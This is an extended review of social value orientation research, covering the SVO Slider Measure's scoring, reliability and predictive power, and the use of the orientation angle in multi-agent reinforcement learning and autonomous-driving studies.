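Kuhlman and Marshello's results suggest that whether a partner is likely to cooperate matters less in itself to proselfs than to prosocial people. Pletzer and colleagues found little sign of this difference. In the ten studies that allowed the comparison, expectations correlated with cooperation at 0.684 among prosocial people and 0.581 among proselfs, a gap that was not statistically significant. In the five of these studies with a single round, the correlation for proselfs was 0.650. This is odd, because someone who cares only about their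 own payoff should defect in a single round whatever they expect. Either many proselfs do care about matching a cooperative partner, or their stated expectations follow from their choices. With so few studies, it is hard to tell which.

#### Allocations after a kind or unkind act

To remove strategic motives, Ackermann and colleagues first had 148 people each choose one of four ways to divide money with a stranger, without telling them that anyone would see the choice. About 74 percent chose 85 for each person, 17 percent chose 100 for themselves and 50 for the other, 5 percent chose 50 and 100, and 4 percent chose 85 and 15.

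Another 148 people then completed the slider measure, in which a higher score means more concern for the other person. They completed it once for a stranger they knew nothing about and once for each of four people from the earlier group, after seeing what that person had chosen. The decisions were for real money. Nobody could retaliate, and the earlier choices could not have been attempts to win favor.

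| Partner's earlier choice (own, other's) | Mean slider score | Participants who lowered their score | Participants who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | 21.1 | | |
| 85, 15 | 12.4 | 60% | 24% |
| 100, 50 | 17.7 | 48% | 30% |
| 85, 85 | 28.7 | 15% | 69% |
| 50, 100 | 28.5 | 16% | 66% |

About ten percent of participants gave the same score in every condition. Prosocial people mostly became less generous to unkind partners, while selfish people mostly became more generous to kind ones. Overall, neither group reacted more than the other. Part of this pattern may come from the measure, because people who start near one end of a scale have more room to move toward the other.

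Inequality aversion is a rival explanation for the shifts. A partner who took 85 and left 15 is 70 ahead, so someone who wants equal final payoffs would treat that partner harshly without any change in preferences. To test this, Ackermann and colleagues looked at 38 people who had leaned toward equality at the start. Only one of them responded to the competitive partner with competitive choices that evened out the payoffs. The most common response was to choose selfishly when hurting the partner would have lowered their own payoff, and to hurt the partner when it would not. Ackermann and colleagues concluded that inequality aversion was not the main cause of the shifts.

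This test is stronger evidence against a concern for equality alone than against Van Lange's mixture of motives. For someone who is 70 points behind, each extra point for themselves also narrows the gap, while each extra point for the partner widens it. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the effective weights become 1.6 on one's own payoff and −0.1 on the partner's. Such a person would hurt the partner when doing so didn't lower their own payoff and would otherwise choose selfishly, which matches the most common response.

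The kind partners are a better test. When the partner had chosen 85 for each person, 69 percent of participants raised their scores, although there was no gap to correct and fixed weights predict the same score as for an unknown stranger. Scores were almost identical for the partner who kept 50 and gave away 100, although that partner was 50 behind and a dislike of inequality should have made participants more generous. It seems that people responded to what the choice revealed about the partner, and that the weights themselves changed.

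The procedure may have exaggerated the effect. Participants saw all four partners in turn and had to write down what they thought of each before choosing, which may have led them to think they should treat the partners differently. Even so, the experiment shows that a person's angle can change with the partner's record.

### Who the partner is, and how people judge them

The weight people place on another person's outcome also depends on who that person is, even before that person has done anything. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 1966 study by Sawyer in which participants had very different orientations toward a friend, an unknown person and an antagonist. They also describe an experiment by Schubert and Lambsdorff with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Palestinian participants rejected offers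 from Israelis more often than offers from other Palestinians. They might have placed less weight on an Israeli's payoff, or taken a less charitable view of why the offer was low.

In 2010 Carsten De Dreu studied conflicts in which people could help their own group with or without harming a rival one. Prosocial people were more willing than proselfs to help their own group, but equally willing to harm the rival. Group membership therefore does not simply scale a person's general concern for others up or down, and an angle measured with an anonymous stranger does little to predict how that person will treat an opposing group.

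Orientation is also related to how people interpret a partner's behavior. In the 1980s and 1990s, Liebrand, Van Lange, Kuhlman and others found that prosocial people tend to judge cooperation and defection in moral terms, as good or bad. Proselfs more often judge them by ability, as strong or weak, or as intelligent or foolish. Psychologists call this the "might versus morality" effect. When a partner cooperates, a prosocial person may see someone honest who deserves cooperation in return, while a proself may see someone naive enough to exploit. These judgments could shape people's decisions or merely justify them afterward.

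## 2011 to 2022: the slider measure and how well it works

Murphy and colleagues designed the SVO Slider Measure, published in 2011, as a more precise alternative to the Ring Measure and the Triple-Dominance Measure. It has six main items, and each offers a range of allocations instead of two or three. On a screen, the person drags a marker along a line, and the payoffs to themselves and a stranger change as it moves. On paper, they mark a point on a line and write the two payoffs beside it, so the researcher can check that they understood the task.

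### Six lines between four points

The items are built from four allocations, one for each idealized type. The altruistic allocation gives 50 to oneself and 100 to the other person, the prosocial one gives 85 to each, the individualistic one gives 100 and 50, and the competitive one gives 85 and 15. Apart from rounding, all four lie on a circle centered on 50 for each person, at 90°, 45°, 0° and −45°. Six straight lines connect these points in pairs, and each line is one item.

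| Item | One end (own, other's) | Other end (own, other's) | Types at the two ends | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | Prosocial, competitive | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | Competitive, individualistic | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | Altruistic, prosocial | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | Altruistic, competitive | 72, 47 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | Individualistic, altruistic | 88, 63 |
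| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | Individualistic, prosocial | 93, 68 |

The last column gives an invented respondent's answers, chosen from the nine allocations per item that *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) lists for the printed version. To score them, the researcher averages each person's payoffs. The respondent's own payoffs add up to 523, an average of 87.17, and the other person's add up to 398, an average of 66.33. Subtracting 50 from each average leaves 37.17 and 16.33. The slider score is the angle whose tangent is 16.33/37.17 (about 0.44), or 23.7°.

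Subtracting 50 from each average payoff means the angle is measured from the center of the circle instead of from a payoff of zero. Without this step, an individualist who averaged 92.5 for themselves and 50 for the other person would score 28° instead of 0°.

A person with fixed weights on the two payoffs would always choose one end of a line, because the weighted sum either rises steadily from one end to the other or stays constant. The respondent's three middle answers must therefore come from something else, such as a wish to compromise.

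### What the ideal types score

A perfectly consistent altruist scores 61.39°, although an altruistic orientation is 90° on the circle. Only three items offer the altruist's favorite allocation. On the others, the best available option is 85 each (twice) or 100 for the altruist and 50 for the other person (once). These choices raise the altruist's own average payoff, which lowers the angle. A perfectly consistent competitor's score, at the other end of the scale, is shifted toward self-interest for the same reason.

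| Type | Angle on the circle | Slider score |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 90° | 61.39° |
| Joint-gain maximizer | 45° | 37.09° to 52.91° |
| Inequality-averse chooser | None | 37.48° |
| Individualist | 0° | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Competitor | −45° | −16.26° |

Two of the types have a range of scores because each is indifferent among the options on one item. The payoffs on item 5 always total 150, so a joint-gain maximizer has no reason to prefer any of them. On item 1, one's own payoff is always 85, so an individualist has no preference either. The figure for the inequality-averse chooser applies to the printed version, where the most even option on item 4 is 63 and 68. With a continuous slider, this person could choose exactly equal payoffs and would score about 36.6°.

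Murphy and colleagues placed the category boundaries halfway between neighboring types. Altruists score above 57.15°, prosocial people between 22.45° and 57.15°, individualists between −12.04° and 22.45°, and competitors below −12.04°. These values look odd because the items compress the 135° between a competitor and an altruist into about 78°.

Because of this squeeze, a slider score is not an estimate of θ. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019), in *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation Slider Measure*, nevertheless suggest using the tangent of the score as the weight on the other person's payoff in economic models. Their example respondent scores 22.8° and gets a weight of 0.42. The conversion gives the wrong weights for pure types. A competitor, who subtracts the other's payoff in full, should have a weight of −1 but gets −0.29, and an altruist, who ignores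 their own payoff, gets only 1.83.

The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' data was 7.82°, the top of the individualist's range. People get this score by taking as much as they can for themselves on items 2 to 6 and giving the stranger the full 85 on item 1, where doing so costs them nothing. Many people classed as individualists therefore seem to care a little about the stranger, but not enough to take less themselves.

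### Separating equality from joint gain

Joint-gain maximizers and inequality-averse choosers can get overlapping scores on the six main items, so nine secondary items are used to distinguish them. Each secondary item includes an allocation that gives both people the same amount, and on most of these items a different allocation has the largest total. For example, one item ranges from 100 for oneself and 70 for the other to 90 for oneself and 100 for the other. An inequality-averse chooser picks 92.5 each, for a total of 185, while a joint-gain maximizer keeps 90 and gives 100, for a total of 190. On three of the nine items, every allocation has the same total, so a joint-gain maximizer has no reason to prefer one over another.

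The researcher measures how far each answer lies from the most equal allocation and from the one with the largest total, then averages each distance over the items. The index is the first average divided by the sum of the two. It is 0 for someone who always chooses equality and 1 for someone who always maximizes the total. It shows which motive dominates but does not estimate the separate weight on equality in Van Lange's three-term model.

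Murphy and colleagues calculated the index for 79 people who had made consistently prosocial choices. The most common result was pure joint-gain maximization, at 29 percent, but 54 percent of the group were closer to equality, 45 percent were closer to joint gain, and one person was exactly in the middle. The paper also gives a median of 0.571, which cannot be right if more than half the scores were below 0.5. The majority for equality was larger in Ackermann and colleagues' later sample.

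Crosetto and colleagues' software calculates the index only for people whose main score is prosocial. An individualist who also dislikes unequal outcomes therefore gets no index, although van den Bergh and colleagues found individualists who demanded equality.

### The first validation

To compare the three measures, Murphy and colleagues invited 56 people to three sessions a week apart. Participants completed two of the measures in each session, so they took each measure twice. In every session, the researchers drew four people by lottery and carried out one of each person's choices, paying them about 82 Swiss francs on average.

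| Measure | Time between tests | Same category both times | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | One week | 89% | 0.915 |
| Ring | Two weeks | 68% | 0.599 |
| Triple-Dominance | One week | 70% | |

The slider clearly did best, although the comparison is slightly unfair to the Ring Measure because its two tests were twice as far apart, giving people more time to change or forget their answers. The samples were also small, with 44 to 46 people completing both tests of each measure.

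The measures agreed only moderately. The slider and the Ring Measure put people in the same category 75 percent of the time, the slider and the Triple-Dominance Measure 74 percent, and the two older measures 67 percent. The slider correlated with the Ring Measure at about 0.65, slightly higher than the correlation between people's Ring Measure scores when they took it twice. Disagreements between the slider and the Ring Measure may therefore come largely from noise in the Ring Measure.

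Murphy and colleagues also checked whether people's answers contradicted each other. Each of the six items sets two of the four points against each other, so together the answers should imply a ranking of the points. Someone who prefers the prosocial point to the individualistic one, the individualistic one to the altruistic one, and the altruistic one to the prosocial one has no consistent ranking. On the slider, 98 percent of participants had a consistent ranking. Only 55 percent of the same people passed the Ring Measure's own consistency test.

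### Careless answers

Passing the slider's test is not very strong evidence that a person answered carefully. Six choices between pairs can come out in 64 ways, and 24 of these fit a ranking of the four points. Someone who picked an end of each line by tossing a coin would therefore pass 37.5 percent of the time.

Bakker and Dijkstra (2021), in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, examined how each measure handles random answers and found that the slider classes the vast majority of them as prosocial or individualistic and very few as altruistic or competitive. This is because the average of all possible answers lies at about 22.6°, almost exactly on the boundary between prosocial and individualistic. A person who marks the middle option on all six printed items scores 22.9° and counts as prosocial.

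Careless participants therefore add similar numbers to the two groups that are already the largest, which blurs the difference between these groups. Since their answers have little to do with how they behave, a study that includes many of them will underestimate how well orientation predicts behavior.

A second check uses the length of the arrow from the center of the circle to a person's average allocation. This length is between 40 and 43 for the ideal types and about 33 for someone who always marks the middle. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, rejected responses with arrows shorter than 35. In their sample of Dutch adults, 9 percent of responses implied no consistent ranking and 7 percent had an arrow that was too short. About 14 percent failed at least one check, compared with 2 percent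 that failed the ranking check in the original study.

A stricter cutoff makes the measure look more reliable. Among people who took part in all six waves of the Dutch study, differences between people accounted for 78 percent of the variation in scores, and changes in each person's scores over time accounted for the rest. Raising the cutoff to 40 increased the share from differences between people to 90 percent, but it meant discarding 36 percent of all responses. It would also remove some people with a clear motive, because a perfectly consistent inequality-averse chooser has an arrow of length 40.5, and one small slip could bring it below the cutoff.

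### Missing competitors

Liu and colleagues compared the slider with the Triple-Dominance Measure in data from 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. Of the people whom the Triple-Dominance Measure could classify, 13.7 percent were competitors, compared with 2.7 percent on the slider. The two measures put a person in the same category 69.6 percent of the time, ranging from 48 percent in South Africa to 81 percent in Switzerland.

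The Triple-Dominance Measure identified 913 competitors. The slider classed 532 of them as individualists, 215 as prosocial and only 166 as competitive. Liu and colleagues attribute this disagreement mainly to differences between the items. All nine Triple-Dominance items have a separate competitive option, but only items 1 and 2 of the slider distinguish competitors from individualists. On the other four slider items, both types prefer the same allocation.

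The slider's competitive category is also very narrow. A perfect competitor scores −16.26°, and the boundary with the individualist category is at −12.04°. Someone who marks the middle of item 2 and gives the competitive answer everywhere else scores −11.8° and counts as an individualist.

Competing also requires a larger sacrifice on the slider than in the Triple-Dominance measure. On slider item 2, a person gives up 15 points to reduce the other's payoff by 35, or about 0.43 per point. In the Triple-Dominance item with options of 540/280 and 480/80, a person gives up 60 to reduce the other's payoff by 200, or 0.30 per point. A mildly competitive person might compete on the Triple-Dominance item but not on the slider item.

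The additional competitors on the Triple-Dominance Measure seem to differ from individualists. Liu and colleagues had participants pick one product from a small set before another person chose. If the set had one orange cap and three blue ones, for example, taking the orange cap left the next person no choice of color. Prosocial people left the unique product 68 percent of the time, individualists 59 percent and competitors 51 percent. Participants also estimated how many of 100 people would return a lost wallet with the $200 still in it. Prosocial people's estimates averaged 41, individualists' 37 and competitors' 32.

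These differences don't prove that 13.7 percent is right. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing a competitive option may change how people choose. They found some sign of this on the slider, where prosocial people chose more generously on items that included such an option. The measured share of competitors therefore depends partly on the questions asked.

Liu and colleagues found that the continuous slider score predicted four outcomes better than the categories from either measure did. The outcomes were choices in the product task, general trust, and expectations about wallets, both in general and in one's own community.

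### Stability over months and years

Psychologists usually treat orientation as a lasting trait, but a one-week retest is too short to show whether it lasts. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues followed 495 people from a representative Dutch panel for six months in 2021, measuring their orientation every month with hypothetical payoffs. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) followed American online workers for four years, using real payments (*Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*). They started with 1,009 people and had 397 in the last wave. The table compares the results with earlier ones.

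| Time between tests | Participants | Correlation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About an hour | 124 | 0.72 | de Matos Fernandes and colleagues, from an earlier study |
| One week | 46 | 0.915 | Murphy and colleagues |
| One week | 820 | 0.79 | Frei and colleagues |
| Three months | 86 | 0.60 | de Matos Fernandes and colleagues, from Bakker and Dijkstra |
| Five months | 495 at the start | 0.66 | de Matos Fernandes and colleagues |
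| Two years | 451 | 0.64 | Frei and colleagues |
| Four years | 397 | 0.58 | Frei and colleagues |

Frei and colleagues give a higher correlation of 0.698 for the three-month study. The original 0.915 is still far above every other figure in the table, including the one for a retest after an hour. A new study with a one-week retest would probably find a correlation nearer 0.8.

Another earlier study, by Reyna and colleagues in Argentina, found a correlation over a week of 0.75 among students who received only a fee for attending and 0.35 among 62 students whose choices affected their pay. Payment is probably not the whole explanation, because both one-week studies in the table also paid people according to their choices.

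The correlation falls slowly after the first week, so much of the variation in scores must be noise rather than lasting change. If nobody's orientation changed within a week, the one-week correlation of 0.79 is below 1 only because of noise. Dividing the four-year correlation of 0.58 by 0.79 then gives a correlation of about 0.73 between people's underlying orientations four years apart.

This calculation is rough because answers become more consistent over the course of a study, either through practice or because less consistent people drop out. In the Dutch panel, the correlation between one month and the next rose from 0.75 at the start to 0.84 at the end. In the American study, the last two waves correlated at 0.78 despite being two years apart.

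People change category more often than one would expect from their scores. On average, 12 percent of the Dutch participants switched category from one month to the next, and those near a boundary were the most likely to switch. For example, if the invented respondent at 23.7° moved one step on item 5, from 88 and 63 to 94 and 56, their score would fall to 21.7° and they would be classified as an individualist. Bakker and Dijkstra found that after three months 78 percent of people were in the same category on the slider, 71 percent on the Ring Measure and 67 percent on the Triple-Dominance Measure.

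#### Between a personality test and a game

Frei and colleagues compared the slider with other ways of measuring how people treat others. A single decision about how to divide 100 points with a stranger had a test-retest correlation of 0.45 over four years, and a single Prisoner's Dilemma choice had one of 0.29. A questionnaire about everyday acts such as giving money to charity reached 0.71. A personality test with only ten questions scored 0.74 to 0.84 over three and a half years. Frei and colleagues conclude that the slider measures a behavioral tendency, which is more stable than a single act but narrower and less stable than a broad personality trait.

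Some items were much more stable than others. Over four years, answers to the item between the altruistic and competitive points correlated at 0.55, but those to the item between the altruistic and prosocial points correlated at only 0.24. Frei and colleagues infer that people are steady about whether to consider someone else and less steady about how much. Another explanation is that most people answer the less stable items the same way. In the Dutch panel, for example, the average answer to item 2 gave the chooser more than 99 of a possible 100 in every month. When answers vary so little, small slips can produce a low correlation.

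Van Lange and colleagues found that prosocial people are more common among older adults. In the four-year study, older participants also scored higher, by about 1° for each decade of age. But participants' scores fell by about 0.6° a year as they aged, which fits a difference between generations better than an effect of experience. However, repeating the task may have made participants more selfish. The decline was smaller, and not statistically significant, among those who completed all six waves.

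All of these figures come from choices involving an anonymous stranger, so they are compatible with Ackermann and colleagues' finding that people's scores change when they learn how a particular partner has behaved.

### Predicting cooperation

Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.239 between slider score and cooperation among only 100 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.42.

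The 2009 meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues gives a better estimate, although it predates the slider and so covers older measures. The average correlation across its 82 studies was 0.30. It was 0.29 in games where people contribute to a common pot and 0.22 in games where they take from a shared resource. Balliet and colleagues found no difference between single-round and repeated games, although they had expected orientation to matter more in single-round ones.

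Selective publication probably accounts for some of the 0.30. Renkewitz, Fuchs and Fiedler (2011) reanalyzed the same studies in *Is there evidence of publication biases in JDM research?* Results from small samples scatter widely, so even if the effect is real, some small studies should find almost nothing. No published study had a p-value above 0.10, while about half the results in the unpublished studies were not significant. The average correlation was 0.35 in the published studies and 0.21 in the unpublished ones.

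Renkewitz and colleagues then tried to correct for the missing results. One method gave a correlation of 0.23 from the published studies and 0.16 from all studies. Another gave values from 0.24 to 0.35, depending on the version and which studies they included. They treat these numbers as a test of how fragile the average is, not as new estimates. They also suggest that the lack of a difference between single-round and repeated games may be an artifact, because including unpublished studies lowered the average for single-round games but hardly changed it for repeated ones.

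In a simplified population where half the people are prosocial and half the people cooperate, such a correlation equals the cooperation rate among prosocials minus the rate among proselfs. The last column gives the chance that ten prosocials, deciding independently, will include more cooperators than ten proselfs.

| Correlation | Prosocial people who cooperate | Proselfs who cooperate | Chance that ten prosocial people cooperate more |
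|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 58% | 42% | 69% |
| 0.23 | 61.5% | 38.5% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 65% | 35% | 88% |

Orientation is a poor predictor of a single decision by one person. Even with a correlation of 0.30, predicting that every prosocial person will cooperate and every proself person will defect is wrong 35 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Predictions about groups are more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out.

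Single choices in a game are also noisy, which limits how well any measure can predict them. In Frei and colleagues' study, people's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma correlated at only 0.33 with their choices two years later. If a lasting disposition produced all of that consistency, even a perfect measure of it could correlate with one choice at no more than the square root of 0.33, or about 0.57. A correlation of 0.23 is about 40 percent of that maximum. Orientation should therefore predict a person's average behavior over many decisions better than it predicts any one of them.

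## 2017 to 2019: shared reward in games and orientation in driving

In 2017 and 2018, researchers at Facebook and DeepMind made learning agents' rewards depend partly on each other's, but they didn't use the angle psychologists use to measure social value orientation. Engineers working on self-driving cars adopted that angle, first because they wanted to predict how human drivers would behave and later because they wanted to set how considerately automated cars would drive.

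### A share of the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent the utility

U = (1 − w)s + wo

where s is the agent's own reward, o is its partner's, and w is its level of prosociality. The formula ranks outcomes exactly as the weighted-sum formula does at the angle whose tangent is w/(1 − w), so a w of 0.5 corresponds to 45° and a w of 1 to 90°. Because w cannot be negative, no agent of this kind is competitive.

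Peysakhovich and Lerer wanted to help agents in Stag Hunts, not to model people. In these games, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner cooperates too. In their basic game, two hunters get 2 each, and a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. They varied the payoff for hunting alone. If it is −2, a selfish agent should hunt only when the chance that its partner will hunt is above 75 percent. For an agent with a w of 0.5, the outcome when only one player hunts is worth −0.5, the average of −2 and 1, whether the hunter is the agent or its partner. Its threshold is therefore only 37.5 percent.

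The threshold matters because agents learn from what their partners do. If both start out doubting that the other will hunt, both forage, and seeing the other forage increases each one's doubt. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's w widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. In experiments with the basic game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. An engineer who cares only about their own agent's reward may therefore increase it by training the agent partly on its partner's reward.

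Making one agent prosocial was not always enough to get agents to coordinate. In a two-player stag hunt on a grid, where the stag chases the nearest agent, one prosocial agent made little difference, though making both prosocial worked better. When five agents were linked in a star, making the central one prosocial greatly raised the chance that all of them would hunt, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when all the agents were linked to each other. In another game, each agent's payoff depended on the lowest effort anyone made, and coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a selfish partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

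### A penalty for unequal reward

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, worked on social dilemmas with five agents. They borrowed a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had published in 1999. For agent i in a group of N, it is

U_i = r_i − (a/(N − 1)) Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (b/(N − 1)) Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents. The first penalty, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, is a times the average amount by which others are ahead. The second, which they liken to guilt, is b times the average amount by which others are behind.

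With two agents, the formula reduces to (1 + a)s − ao for the one that is behind and (1 − b)s + bo for the one that is ahead. An agent therefore puts a negative weight on the other's reward when it is behind and a positive weight when it is ahead. The best results came with a = 5 and b = 0.05. At a = 5, an agent that is behind puts a weight of 6 on its own reward and −5 on the other's, which gives an angle of about −40°, close to a pure competitor's.

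Hughes and colleagues compared agents' running totals of reward, in which older rewards count for less. Agents in these games eat apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little.

Guilt worked well in Clean Up, the game in which apples stop growing unless someone cleans the river. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned. Guilt penalizes an agent at once for staying in the orchard while others go without apples, whereas the harm from a dirty river builds up slowly and is hard to trace to its cause. When the researchers delayed the penalty, guilt no longer helped. Guilt also had to be widespread, because agents without it exploited those that had it.

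Envy did not help in Clean Up, but it did in Harvest, where apples regrow only if enough other apples remain nearby. Agents could fine each other, which reduced the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. One envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that took too many apples. However, the group lost a large part of its reward to fines.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a 2022 conference paper, combines a weight on others' reward with a preference for equality and applies both to the rewards agents expect in the future. In Clean Up and Harvest, its agents earned more in total than inequity-averse agents did, and their rewards were more equal.

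### Estimating a driver's angle

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, took the angle directly from psychology, and Paul Van Lange edited the paper for the journal. They treat driving as a series of social dilemmas. A driver who lets someone merge loses a little time, but if nobody lets others merge, traffic gets worse for everyone. In their model, each driver maximizes the weighted sum of their own reward and the other driver's.

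A self-driving car cannot give the driver in the next lane a questionnaire, so it has to infer the angle from how that driver moves:

1. The researchers first learn a reward function from recordings of human driving. They search for weights on things like delay, comfort and distance to other cars that make the recorded driving look close to optimal.
2. For each candidate θ, the program computes a Nash equilibrium, a set of paths in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. This gives a predicted path for the driver.
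3. The program compares each predicted path with the actual one. The closer they are, the more likely it considers that θ.
4. It uses the most likely θ to predict what the driver will do next, and repeats the process as new observations arrive.

Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The table gives the error in predicted position relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes.

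| Model | Relative mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline without interaction | 1.000 |
| Interacting drivers, all at 0° | 0.947 |
| Interacting drivers, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Interacting drivers, angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The paper's headline figure, a 25 percent reduction in error, compares the last row with the first. About a fifth of that reduction comes from modeling interaction between drivers. Re-estimating the angle lowers the error by about 20 percent compared with treating drivers as interacting but selfish. The errors are squared, so a 25 percent reduction means the typical distance error falls by about 13 percent.

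Fitting any extra number to each driver should improve predictions somewhat. The first step gives every driver the same reward function, so the fitted angle can reflect other differences, such as being in more of a hurry than average or slower to notice a gap. The lower error shows that the angle is useful for prediction, but not that it measures concern for others.

In the simulated left turns, an automated car waited while two individualistic drivers went past, then turned when an altruistic one slowed down. MIT CSAIL's announcement of the work, *Predicting people's driving personalities*, said the system was not yet robust enough for real roads.

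### The angle as a setting for automated cars

An automated car also needs its own angle. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could choose it, or that it could change with the situation. Later researchers included the angle in the reward from which the car learned to drive.

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained four automated cars in simulated highway traffic that another vehicle was trying to join. A second angle divided each car's concern between other automated cars and human drivers. When only one car was altruistic, 74.4 percent of merges failed, compared with 12.2 percent when all four were. The altruistic car could open a gap only if the others made room.

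Toghi and colleagues then looked for the angle that produced the fewest crashes and failed merges, and found it between 0° and 90°. These tests used simple programs in place of human drivers. In a companion paper, *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021), the team acknowledges that it used neither real drivers nor realistic driving data.

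In *RACE-SM*, Poots (2024) assigned the angle to the merging car instead. Poots cites Crosato and colleagues, who had used orientation to vary how automated cars treat pedestrians, as a model for the reward. The table shows results from 100 simulated merges at each angle.

| Angle of the merging car | Collisions | Merges with hard braking | Merges far from the middle of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
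| 0° | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| 45° | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 90° | 0 | 7 | 36 |

The middle setting did best, although with so few merges the difference between 2 and 7 cases of hard braking could be due to chance. The poor result at 90° also depends on how Poots divided the reward. The part for other drivers rewards large gaps, a central position and not slowing the car behind. The penalty for going faster than the car ahead belongs to the merging car's own part, which has no weight at 90°. In four of the seven cases at 90°, the merging car itself had to brake hard. If the penalty had been in the part for other drivers, the fully altruistic car might have driven better.

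A decomposed game avoids this problem because both people receive the same kind of payoff, in money or points. In driving, the designer decides how to define and scale each party's reward. If Poots had doubled the other drivers' part, a car set to 45° would have given that part the same weight as a car set to about 63° does now. An angle of 45° in one driving study therefore may not mean the same as 45° in another, or in a person.

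Papers still used the angle in 2025 and 2026. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates it to predict where vehicles will go, and assumes that a driver's preferences stay consistent for a limited time. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses it to represent differences among human drivers at a congested bottleneck. In that paper, the social term in the formula is the extra delay that one more vehicle causes for everyone.

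*SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single scale confuses reckless drivers, who have little concern for anyone's safety, including their own, with selfish drivers, who care a great deal about their own. It also objects that drivers cannot see where others are trying to go, so they can be considerate of another driver's safety and comfort, which they can infer, but not of that driver's goal.

### Trait or maneuver

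Schwarting and colleagues describe the angle as part of a driver's personality, but their results fit better if the angle describes the maneuver. In one merge from the highway data, a driver looks individualistic at two seconds and leaves no room for the merging car. By five seconds the driver has dropped back and looks more prosocial, then closes the gap after the merge and looks individualistic again. On the slider measure, by contrast, scores taken a week apart correlate at about 0.79.

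The best fixed angle accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over a model of selfish interacting drivers. The researchers fitted that angle separately to each merge, so the result doesn't show that a person's orientation is stable from one encounter to the next. They also found that merging drivers looked more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. The simpler explanation is that anyone who needs to get into a lane has to be a little assertive, though competitive people may change lanes more often.

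Fitting an angle to driving also makes it hard to separate a driver's motives from their expectations, a problem that decomposed games were meant to remove. A driver may brake out of consideration, or because they expect the other car to pull in regardless. The equilibrium model assumes that drivers anticipate each other correctly, so a driver's misjudgment of the other car shows up as a change in orientation. The estimate is also uninformative when no other car is in the way. In a simulation where the true angle was 80°, the program found it only while the two cars were interacting, and the estimate drifted off again afterward.

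In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues go furthest in treating orientation as something that changes from moment to moment. They had 96 people play 3,456 short games, averaging about six seconds, in which one player controlled a car and the other a pedestrian crossing its path. They recorded both players' movements twenty times a second and used them to calculate an angle for each player at every moment. The tangent of a player's angle is the other player's reward divided by the player's own, and both rewards depend on speed and distance traveled. In the best-coordinated games, the two angles quickly came to add up to about 90°, with one player going ahead and the other yielding.

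Yielding in this game need not be altruistic. The first player across earned 50 points, while in a collision the driver lost 100 and the pedestrian 150, so a selfish player should also give way to someone who is clearly not going to stop. The 90° total is also partly built into the formulas. Each player's average speed so far raises their own reward and the other player's "reward to other" by the same factor, which cancels when the two angles are combined, leaving the players' current speed. The angles add up to less than 90° when the pair's current speed, adjusted for the difference between cars and pedestrians, is above the average in the data, and to more than 90° when it is below.

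The measure can still be useful. Yang and colleagues included it in a language model's instructions, along with two principles about predictability and who has the advantage. They then trained a faster program to imitate the model's decisions. When 24 new participants played with that program, the combined score of human and program was 43 percent higher than that of pairs of humans.

Researchers could test whether driving also reveals a trait by giving the same people an allocation task and recording them over many merges, in both roles. Even if single merges are noisy, a person's average angle over dozens of them could correlate with their slider score. Researchers would have to control for role, because in Yang and colleagues' games, where people took turns as driver and pedestrian, the car was more likely to go first even from equivalent starting positions.

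## 2020: the angle as a target share of reward

In 2020, McKee, Gemp and colleagues at DeepMind put the psychologists' angle, θ, into the reward of agents that learn in groups. Griesinger and Livingston had treated θ as the direction in which a person most wants outcomes to move. In the DeepMind formula, θ is a target for how an agent's reward should compare with the rest of the group's.

### A penalty for missing the target

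The comparison uses the observed reward angle, φ. If s is the agent's own reward and o is the mean reward of the other agents in its group, then

φ = arctan(o / s)

This angle is 0° if the agent has earned something and the others nothing, 45° if it has earned exactly what the others have on average, and 90° if only the others have earned anything. The target-share formula is

U = s − w |θ − φ|

The agent counts its own reward in full whatever its θ. The reward function then subtracts a penalty for the gap between the target angle and the observed angle, with the weight w setting the penalty per degree. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) call this a penalty-based approach and replace it with the weighted-sum formula.

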